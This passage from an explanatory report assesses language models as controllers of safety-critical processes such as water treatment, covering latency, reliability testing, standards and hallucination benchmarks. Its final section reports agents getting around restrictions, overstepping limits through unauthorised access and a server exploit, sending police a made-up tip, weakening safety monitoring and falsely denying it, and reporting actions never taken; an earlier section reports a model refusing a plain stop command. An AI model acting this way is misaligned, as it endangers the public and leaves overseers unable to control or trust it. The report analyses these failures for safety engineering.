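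A supervisor usually has even more time. The fast controller keeps the process steady between the supervisor's decisions, and if a call to the model fails, the last target stays in effect. But a supervisor that keeps correcting the target based on the result forms a second, slower loop around the first, and the same formula applies to that loop. Joo and Kim's chamber took about three hours to respond to a change in temperature, so prompting the agent every ten minutes was frequent enough.

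Latency is therefore a good argument against letting a language model balance a drone or steer around a pedestrian, but a poor one against letting it choose a reservoir level.

### Talk2Drive

Talk2Drive is an open-source system that lets a person direct a car by speaking. Speech-recognition software turns the words into text. A language model receives this text and a description of the traffic situation, and its output selects a script that drives the car, such as one for adjusting speed, changing lanes or stopping. The model chooses the manoeuvre but does not control the steering from moment to moment.

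In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues tested the system off the road with four models. They spoke 30 commands to a laptop for each model, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. The average time from speech to script was 1.8 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 86 metres in 3.1 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before answering, took up to 105 seconds, in which the car would travel nearly three kilometres. That delay would be barely acceptable even for the slow tank in the table, so engineers have to plan for the slowest answer as well as the average one.

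The researchers conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars. They tested only one preview model in one configuration, which is weak evidence about the whole class, but any model would need a guaranteed maximum response time.

They treated three other kinds of failure as hazards:

- **Refusal.** Told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three models chose to stop.
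- **Acting on garbled speech.** In one run the software turned "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" into the single word "you". The model still chose to stop, which happened to be right.
- **The wrong kind of manoeuvre.** The speech software returned nothing at all for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude changed to the left lane.

The models agreed with Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules on only 57% to 70% of commands, but the rules are themselves questionable, so this figure does not measure accuracy. For example, the rules map "Please speed up" to a left lane change, and all four models made the same choice. The test shows that these failures can happen, but 30 commands per model are too few to show how often. The refusal also came from by far the oldest of the four models. The garbled speech is harder to attribute to a model's age, because even a better language model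 cannot recover words that never reached it.

Feakins and colleagues propose a structured safety argument. It starts from the claim that the feature is acceptably safe in a particular vehicle and traces one hazard, delayed steering, to two causes. The first is that the model does not do what the driver intends. To address this, the manufacturer would select a suitable model, test it in the vehicle's own setting and add guardrails, including a monitor that runs while the car drives. The second is that the model responds too slowly, so the manufacturer would choose computing hardware and a model to match the deadline and keep measuring response times. The researchers mark several branches of the argument as incomplete, partly because it is unclear how the monitor would work. They also identify a problem that no carmaker can solve alone. Safety engineers normally trace a learned component back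 to the data it came from, but a company that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training.

### Learned controllers that do not use language

Neural networks already control some demanding equipment, but each network handles only a narrow task. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to score higher.

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in Nature that such a network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion machine. It read magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers trained it in a simulator, then used it on the real machine, where it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. A language model that takes three seconds to answer would miss 30,000 of these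 updates.

Google's data centres are a closer match for what language models could do. In 2016 the company reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. In 2018 it let a newer version control the cooling directly. The system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and saved about 30% on average. The local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators.

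The chemical industry followed in early 2022, when the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation section for 35 days. The system set valves that people had adjusted by hand because ordinary controllers could not manage the process. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual operation.

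These cases weaken the objection that an opaque network should never control a plant. They also weaken the case for using a language model, because a much smaller network did each job. A narrow controller has a fixed list of inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it on one machine over that machine's operating range. It also doesn't read text, which protects it from prompt injection. But this means it can't use written warnings as the sewer agents did, so a language model is worth considering where such warnings matter and a decision can wait a few seconds.

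### Where language models work in 2026

Engineers describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels according to its distance from the physical process. The guidance from CISA and its partners lists typical uses of AI at each level. Applied to the water works, it looks like this:

| Level | What it contains | At the water works | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
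| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, feed pump | None, but a source of data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The computer that sets the dose | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screen and alarms | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Data archive for all the wells | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
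| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, email, reports | Language models and agents |

The guidance places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data copied out of the plant's network. But an agent running on one level can affect another. If a model on the office network has permission to change a chlorine target, it performs a level 2 function, and the utility should judge the risk by that permission rather than by the server's location.

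Every night, a set of language-model agents at the California Independent System Operator now reviews requests to take power plants or lines out of service. The operator runs most of the state's grid and, as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and answers questions about procedures with citations. Other agents watch critical outages and raise alerts.

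Human reviewers keep the final decision. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for the operator, promised during the pilot that the system's suggestions would remain advisory (*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*). Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, gives times but no error rate. The error rate matters if reviewers come to rely on the nightly report.

Nuclear plants use language models mainly to find documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes NIVA, which became available in August 2026 to US plants in the participating industry groups. One assistant answers questions about regulations and technical reports, and another searches records of past events at other plants. A third, for troubleshooting, is still in development, and none of the three operates a reactor. Atomic Canyon's founder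 told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool — with Nvidia backing* (2026), that the aim was to help workers do more, not to replace them.

Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI agents to prepare studies of how new power plants would affect its grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, a figure that comes from Amazon, the supplier. Conventional simulation software still runs the physics calculations, and engineers make the decisions.

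Work on control rooms is less advanced. A US national laboratory has built eGridGPT, which includes a tool that uses an on-site model to help operators interpret alarms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists obstacles to wider use. Utilities avoid the cloud for security reasons, confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, and models give probable answers about a grid that obeys physical laws. Choi also asks how AI would fit into a system that certifies its human operators.

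All of these systems are advisers, and so far agents have changed set-points on real equipment only in experiments such as Joo and Kim's. Utilities have a practical reason to be slow to give AI that control, because an investigator looking into a chlorine dosing error would first ask what the system had read, what it had done and why. According to an expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), most utilities could not reconstruct this.

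## What evidence a safety-critical controller needs

Records help investigators explain an accident, but safety engineers also want evidence beforehand that accidents will be rare enough. For protective systems that depend on electronics or software, they usually follow IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, or an industry-specific standard derived from it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the method, which covers a system's whole life from the first concept to decommissioning.

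### From hazard analysis to safety case

The first step is a hazard analysis. People who know the plant identify what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences, initially assuming there are no safety systems. At the water works, the feed pump could stop, the analyser could stick, or heavy rain could wash in more organic matter than the usual dose can handle. The owner then compares each risk with the level it is willing to accept. If a risk is too high, a safety function is one way to reduce it.

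Engineers then write a specification. For the shut-off at the water works, it might require the valve to close within a minute of the residual falling below 0.2 mg/L. The specification also sets how rarely the function may fail, using one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
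| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand figures apply to functions that the plant needs less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shut-off. The hourly figures apply to functions that it needs more often or all the time. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If a thousand towns each ran a controller with that rate all the time, they would together have nearly one dangerous failure a year on average.

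With a good safety function, the controller can be less reliable, but only up to a point. Suppose the shut-off fails once in 200 demands, which is within SIL 2, and the residual falls too low once a year. The town then receives badly disinfected water about once in 200 years. If the utility installs a language model that lets the residual fall too low every month, the town will receive badly disinfected water about once in 17 years, even with the same shut-off.

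A SIL also determines how engineers build the function, because a calculated failure probability leaves out some kinds of mistake. For software written from scratch, IEC 61508 highly recommends programming languages with strict automatic checks and discourages features that are hard to verify, such as pointers and recursion. The manufacturer ABB bans loops in safety programs written in one of its controller languages. These restrictions keep the program simple enough for people to verify fully.

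At each stage of the design, engineers check the result against the specification from the stage before. They test the complete system at the plant before it starts up. The owner can then present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, the owner might use valve test records to argue that the shut-off valve will close, and argue separately that staff would notice a stuck analyser. For as long as the plant runs, staff record failures, recalculate the failure rate and test more often if the rate is too high. Engineers may have to revisit the hazard analysis even for a change as small as a new set-point.

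### How much testing a failure rate requires

Software can be given a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program's faults are present from the start, but its failures occur unpredictably because its inputs arrive unpredictably. In a language model, random sampling of tokens adds to this unpredictability.

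If each trial has a chance p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value of p that they cannot reject therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

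p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. To show that a shut-off fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the limit for SIL 3, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a failure. If one demand fails, they need about 4,700 in total. With no failures, SIL 1 requires about 30 demands, SIL 2 about 300 and SIL 4 about 30,000.

For a function that runs continuously, the same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure, and showing SIL 1, the lowest level, takes 34 years.

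A perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 questions supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. A supervisor that sets a chlorine target every hour makes about 8,770 decisions a year, so the bound allows up to 26 wrong decisions a year. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 questions would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time. The bound also applies only to questions drawn the same way as the benchmark's, and few benchmarks draw their questions from a year of plant operation. Carchidi (2026) argues in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that benchmark scores have risen without a matching rise in guaranteed performance. The arithmetic supports his argument, because even a perfect score on a benchmark of ordinary size is too little evidence for a safety-critical controller.

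Aviation needs far more evidence than a water works. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for its first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why regulators set such targets anyway. If one critical system has a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

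Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing by a different method. If a program has run for some time without failing, and there was no prior evidence about its reliability, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. For example, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one command and control system in which, after the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After the 130th, it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

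Engineers therefore need other grounds for trusting a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini list several that work well outside software, including well-understood theory, generous margins, simple design and small changes to a proven design. They found them all weaker for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The restrictions on loops and pointers matter because they support a claim that testing alone cannot support.

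### Why language models are harder to test

A language model has very little of this other evidence, starting with the specification. Lundteigen notes that the training data specify an AI system only implicitly. Most of a general-purpose model's training data have nothing to do with chlorine. The utility can write instructions in the prompt, but a tester cannot determine from "keep the water safe and avoid needless shutdowns" which of two doses is right during a storm. An engineer can specify the permitted range of the residual, but it is much harder to specify how the model should respond to every combination of weather warning, maintenance note and complaint.

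The variety of inputs causes a second difficulty. The simple dosing rule reads one number, so a tester could run it on every reading from 0 to 5 mg/L in steps of 0.01. Nobody can test every input to a context window with thousands of tokens. The rule of three needs only a random sample that matches the inputs the plant will produce, but testers can't draw one because those inputs include emails that haven't been written yet. Testers also can't reliably infer how software will handle one input from its results on similar ones. An engineer who knows that a beam holds ten tonnes can assume that it holds nine, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software can fail on one specific combination of events and work on everything near it.

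Even a large sample can come from the wrong conditions. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use the result from one site to predict reliability at the next. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, warns that training can also overemphasise common data and neglect rare but critical conditions, which a safety case has to cover.

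Carchidi gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted service that day. Stopping was safer than guessing, but many cars met the same unusual condition at once. Their earlier trips, however numerous, were not independent trials of a citywide power cut.

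All these figures apply only if nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail. An attacker would do so, which means a low failure rate on ordinary inputs can't be used to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

Finally, updates make earlier evidence out of date. ISO/IEC's report warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines its verification, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Suppose a water works runs one copy of a model for six months without a dangerous failure and then installs the next version. Those 4,380 hours support an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, roughly 70 times too high for SIL 1, and they apply to a model the plant no longer uses. The utility can keep the old version if its contract allows, but that version's faults would remain.

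Experience with earlier versions is only partial evidence about a new one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior knowledge. Eight successful versions in a row would give a 90% chance that the ninth meets its target, which is encouraging for office software but far too low for a shut-off. The formula also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, but developers of language models often advertise how much has changed.

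### What simulation, parallel testing and proof can add

The 3,400 years of testing are less of an obstacle for slow processes than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets even their aviation target. They set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow, but slow processes are the ones that give a language model time to answer.

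The supervisor that sets a chlorine target once an hour would have to make 30 million decisions to cover 3 × 10⁷ hours. At 3 seconds per decision, one copy of the model would need almost three years, and a thousand copies in parallel would need about 25 hours. A utility, or more realistically a group of utilities, could afford that. A simulator could also check many of the results automatically by calculating whether the residual at the taps stayed within its limits. Without such a check, a person would have to judge 30 million decisions, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

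The simulator then becomes the weak point, because it has to generate 3,400 years of believable weather, equipment faults and messages, including the rare combinations that cause accidents. If one hour in 100,000 brings a condition that the simulator omits, and the model handles that condition badly, the model's true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, however many simulated hours it completes without failing. Simulation is still very useful for finding faults, since a failure in the simulator is a good reason for the utility not to install the model.

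Utilities could also pool real experience. If a thousand plants ran the same version for six months without a dangerous failure, their 4.4 million hours would support an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, within the range for SIL 2. To avoid exposing anyone to the untested model, utilities could let it choose targets without carrying them out while the existing controller runs the plant. But this test wouldn't show how the plant would respond to the model's choices, or how the model would recover from its own mistakes. A storm that covers half the plants would also count as far fewer than 500 independent tests.

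Having two models from different companies check each other would probably help, since they may not share the same blind spots, but someone would have to measure how much, so it may not reduce the testing needed. In experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to similar mistakes and partly to some inputs being difficult for everyone.

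Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a written property in every case, including untested ones. Engineers could prove that the program between the model and the pump never passes on a target outside a permitted range. Models that can write millions of lines of checked proof may make this work much cheaper. But the proof would not cover the model's choice within that range, because nobody has a formal statement of the right choice. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had an exact statement from 1859 and was proved in November 2026.

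A proof also applies to a mathematical model of the plant. It may assume that the analyser reads correctly, in which case it no longer applies if the analyser sticks. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about all software proofs, and better theorem-proving does not remove this limitation.

### How standards treat learned components

According to Lundteigen, the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. She explains this by comparing AI with properties the standard expects of safety software, such as a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. She adds that a trained system might cover more situations than its designers first considered, which could improve safety.

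Engineers once had similar doubts about ordinary software. Before the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was less transparent, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, grew out of efforts to use software safely. The ban on AI may therefore be temporary too. But software gained acceptance through restrictions that made it checkable, and nobody has found equivalent restrictions for large language models.

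Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote that none of the people he knew who were working on the standard's next edition saw a way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements, or expected to find one soon. He was just as sceptical about conventional code written by a language model, because the standard has more than 50 documentation requirements and a model might generate a false claim that they had been met. Automated checks can catch errors in code from tools such as LLM4PLC, but a safety function would still need the documents, and people would have to take responsibility for them.

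ISO/IEC TR 5469 was a first attempt to guide the use of AI in safety-related systems. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a design tool. It also sorts AI technologies into three classes: class I fits existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. A large language model most likely belongs in class III for now, since there is no accepted way to specify or verify one.

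The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this guidance into requirements for use alongside the existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Ladkin describes its subject as "encapsulated" deep networks, which are enclosed within a larger system. Comments on the draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

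Voting on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft of Part 1 published by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software, and class II software if it also meets the requirements of TS 22440. It does not list class III as covered, although it allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs class III software. The computer running a language model could therefore have a safety rating even though the model has none. BSI's draft of Part 3, on software, mentions classes II and III but does not make clear how it treats them.

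ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see a pedestrian against the sun. Language model errors are often of this kind. The standard also has an annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 specifically covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262, the established car safety standard.

Feakins and colleagues found that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both leave gaps for language models. ISO 21448 covers slow answers, but solutions for the models they tested remain incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for "value alignment", meaning that a system behaves in line with human values and its intended purpose, but covers this in only a few short sections. It suggests specifying the values, which for a purchased language model usually means writing them into the prompt. Nobody has shown that this is enough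 for a safety-critical task. It also suggests training the model with a reward for good behaviour, but that is expensive and mostly under the developer's control. The adversarial and robustness testing it suggests is more practical for a carmaker, but is subject to the limits on testing already described.

### The accident record as an alternative

Supporters of a more permissive approach can reply that people don't meet these standards either. Jones's comparison with human drivers suggests a different test, in which a model qualifies if it causes fewer accidents than the system it replaces. Despite their doubts about software, Littlewood and Strigini accepted a version of this test. They wrote that human surgeons make enough mistakes for a moderately dependable robot to often reduce the risk, partly by operating where a surgeon could not.

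Safety engineers call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", and ISO/IEC's report lists the term.

This test can be far easier to meet. Suppose human operators at an average plant let badly disinfected water through once in 20 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a model does no worse would take 60 plant-years without such a failure, which 60 plants could provide in one year. Insisting on 3,400 years could leave a worse system in place indefinitely, and the people who drink its water would face the added risk. This is a serious argument for the easier test where operators are scarce or poorly trained.

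But an accident record can rest on false evidence, as at Walkerton, where the made-up logs would have counted in the crew's favour. Even 20 years without an outbreak would support an upper bound of only about one outbreak every seven years. Fatal accidents are too rare at any one plant to estimate their rate well from its own history, and the same is true of a model's history. A fair comparison needs pooled records from many plants and some measure of near misses, such as how often the chlorine residual fell below its limit.

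The choice of comparison also matters. A model might outperform a careless crew and still be a poor purchase if the same money would buy a continuous monitor and an automatic shut-off.

The lower bar is most useful for a model that advises operators or supervises ordinary controllers, with an independent shut-off behind it. It doesn't help a model that would replace the shut-off, because the model must then match a sensor, a threshold and a valve. If that equipment fails once in 200 demands, the model needs about 600 demands without a failure to show that it is as good, the same number it would need if that failure rate were an absolute requirement.

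## How models fail when nobody is attacking them

However many trials a utility runs, they have to include the situations in which the controller is likely to fail. Engineers know that pumps wear out and that analysers stick or drift, so they test for those faults. Language models fail in less familiar ways, even in ordinary use. They state falsehoods with confidence and give different answers to the same question. As agents, they sometimes carry on with a task after reaching a limit that should have stopped them.

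### Confident falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The paper traces such answers to both stages of training. In the first, a network learns to produce text like its training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model can serve as a sorter if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would therefore also be good at sorting. It follows that where sorting is hard, the model will write falsehoods, at a rate of roughly

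error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full formula subtracts two corrections. Both are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a sorter can learn. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times. A water works depends on rare facts. The amount of chlorine that one town's well water uses up after heavy rain may appear in a single consultant's report or in no document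 at all.

The second stage of training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who train models to score well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

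The paper proposes stating a penalty in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If its chance of being right is p, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, because harm differs from one use to another. A water utility could match them because it has only one use in mind. If it judged that a wrong chlorine target does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should change the target only when it is more than 99.9% confident. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and Kalai and colleagues note that the second stage of training can make it less accurate.

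### Measuring how often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests what models can recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although it answered only 20% of the questions wrongly. A model that got 95 right and 5 wrong would have a rate of 100%. The rate therefore describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but doesn't measure how often that happens.

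Artificial Analysis reported these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus scored 48 and Carbon 54. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Carbon's profile is better for a plant because it includes far fewer wrong answers, provided that something safe happens when the model gives no answer. For example, the ordinary controller could keep the last valid target.

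Guessing seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models in the first version of the test but a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Within a year, another Google model had reached 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The next Astra model scored 59%, but Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise may not be real.

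OpenAI's own figures are much lower. Fortune (2026) found that the launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and that a copy archived three hours later listed 2%. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can both be correct, because the questions and the denominator may differ. But a utility that compared one supplier's 2% with another's 11% without checking the definitions could easily buy the wrong model.

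None of these rates covers the mistakes a controller would be most likely to make. A model at the water works would have the readings and the manual in its context window, and its worst errors would contradict them. In a simple case from Kalai and colleagues, one model was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A newer kind of model, which spelled the word out letter by letter before answering, correctly found one. Such reasoning removes some errors, but Joo and Kim's agents still reported set-point changes they had never made, even though they had access to the correct record.

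### Different answers to the same question

A second problem is that a model can give different outputs for the same input, as it did when it gave three birthdays for Kalai. This has two causes, and engineers can remove both.

The first is random token sampling. It stops mattering if the software always picks the most likely token or reuses a recorded random seed.

The second comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a computer keeps only four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A language model adds up a vast number of products for each token, and on a shared server the order of the additions can depend on how many other customers' requests the machine is handling. The difference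 is normally too small to matter. But if "2" and "3" are almost equally likely as the next token, it can change which one ranks first, and every token after that may then change too.

A utility can avoid this by running a fixed version of the model on its own hardware, with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The network's weights don't change between runs, so the same input will always produce the same output. This usually makes the model somewhat slower, which is acceptable when the process it controls is slow.

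Repeatability makes faults easier to investigate because engineers can replay an incident exactly, but it doesn't make the model's answers correct. A repeatable model that misreads a certain kind of maintenance note will misread it every time.

Removing a language model's randomness also helps less than one might expect in a running plant, because the model never receives the same input twice. The time changes, the residual moves from 0.31 to 0.32 mg/L, and somebody words a log entry differently. Engineers therefore care more about whether similar inputs lead to similar outputs. The simple dosing rule guarantees this. With a gain of 2, a change of 0.01 in the reading changes the dose by 0.02. A language model has no such guarantee, even without randomness.

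Tests with repeated attempts give some idea of how consistent current models are. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a data-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard, a success rate of about 91% per attempt would give this result, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. At the other extreme, the model might be perfectly consistent, always getting the same 62.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong, in which case its success rate per attempt would be 62.5%.

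The second kind of model could be more useful to a plant despite its lower average, because engineers could learn from testing which tasks it always fails and give those to something else. They couldn't do this with the first kind, which might fail any task on any day.

Random variation can also help reveal when a model is guessing. Guesses often differ, so a program can ask the same question several times and act only if the answers agree. The three different birthdays would have failed this check. If the utility removes all randomness, it loses the check. The check also misses errors that a model repeats, and the model that miscounted the Ds was wrong all ten times.

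### Carrying on past a restriction

An agent can also do harm while working on exactly the task it was given. Anthropic disclosed several sets of such incidents in 2026. In the first, disclosed in July, some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

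Both the test setup and Claude's own behavior contributed to the incidents. Anthropic found in its September assessment that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. It also described a "willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Both findings matter for a plant, where staff run drills and engineers test software on simulators. A model that mistakes a live plant for an exercise could take risks that nobody intended.

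In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases from evaluations and internal use. It described most of them as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, one model found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a separate run, Haiku sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. Its instructions for that run barred logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

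OpenAI made similar disclosures on 20 October, describing two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Training can produce this behaviour much as it produces guessing. If a training exercise rewards finishing the task but not stopping at a limit, a workaround gets the same reward as an honest solution. Anthropic is removing or repairing exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

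Suppose the residual at the water works is 0.3 mg/L, the target is 0.5, and the pump's software limits each dose increase to a small amount. The right response is to wait or call an operator. A persistent agent might instead make many small increases in rapid succession, use a maintenance password found in a manual, or recalibrate the analyser so that it reads 0.5. Each could look like success in a log that records only whether the residual reached its target. Recalibrating the analyser would produce false readings, as happened at Walkerton, but without anyone intending to deceive.

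Such situations arise in any plant, because equipment breaks and targets become unreachable. Greater capability can make them worse. A weaker model that received the university's error message would have had to give up, because it couldn't have found the flaw.

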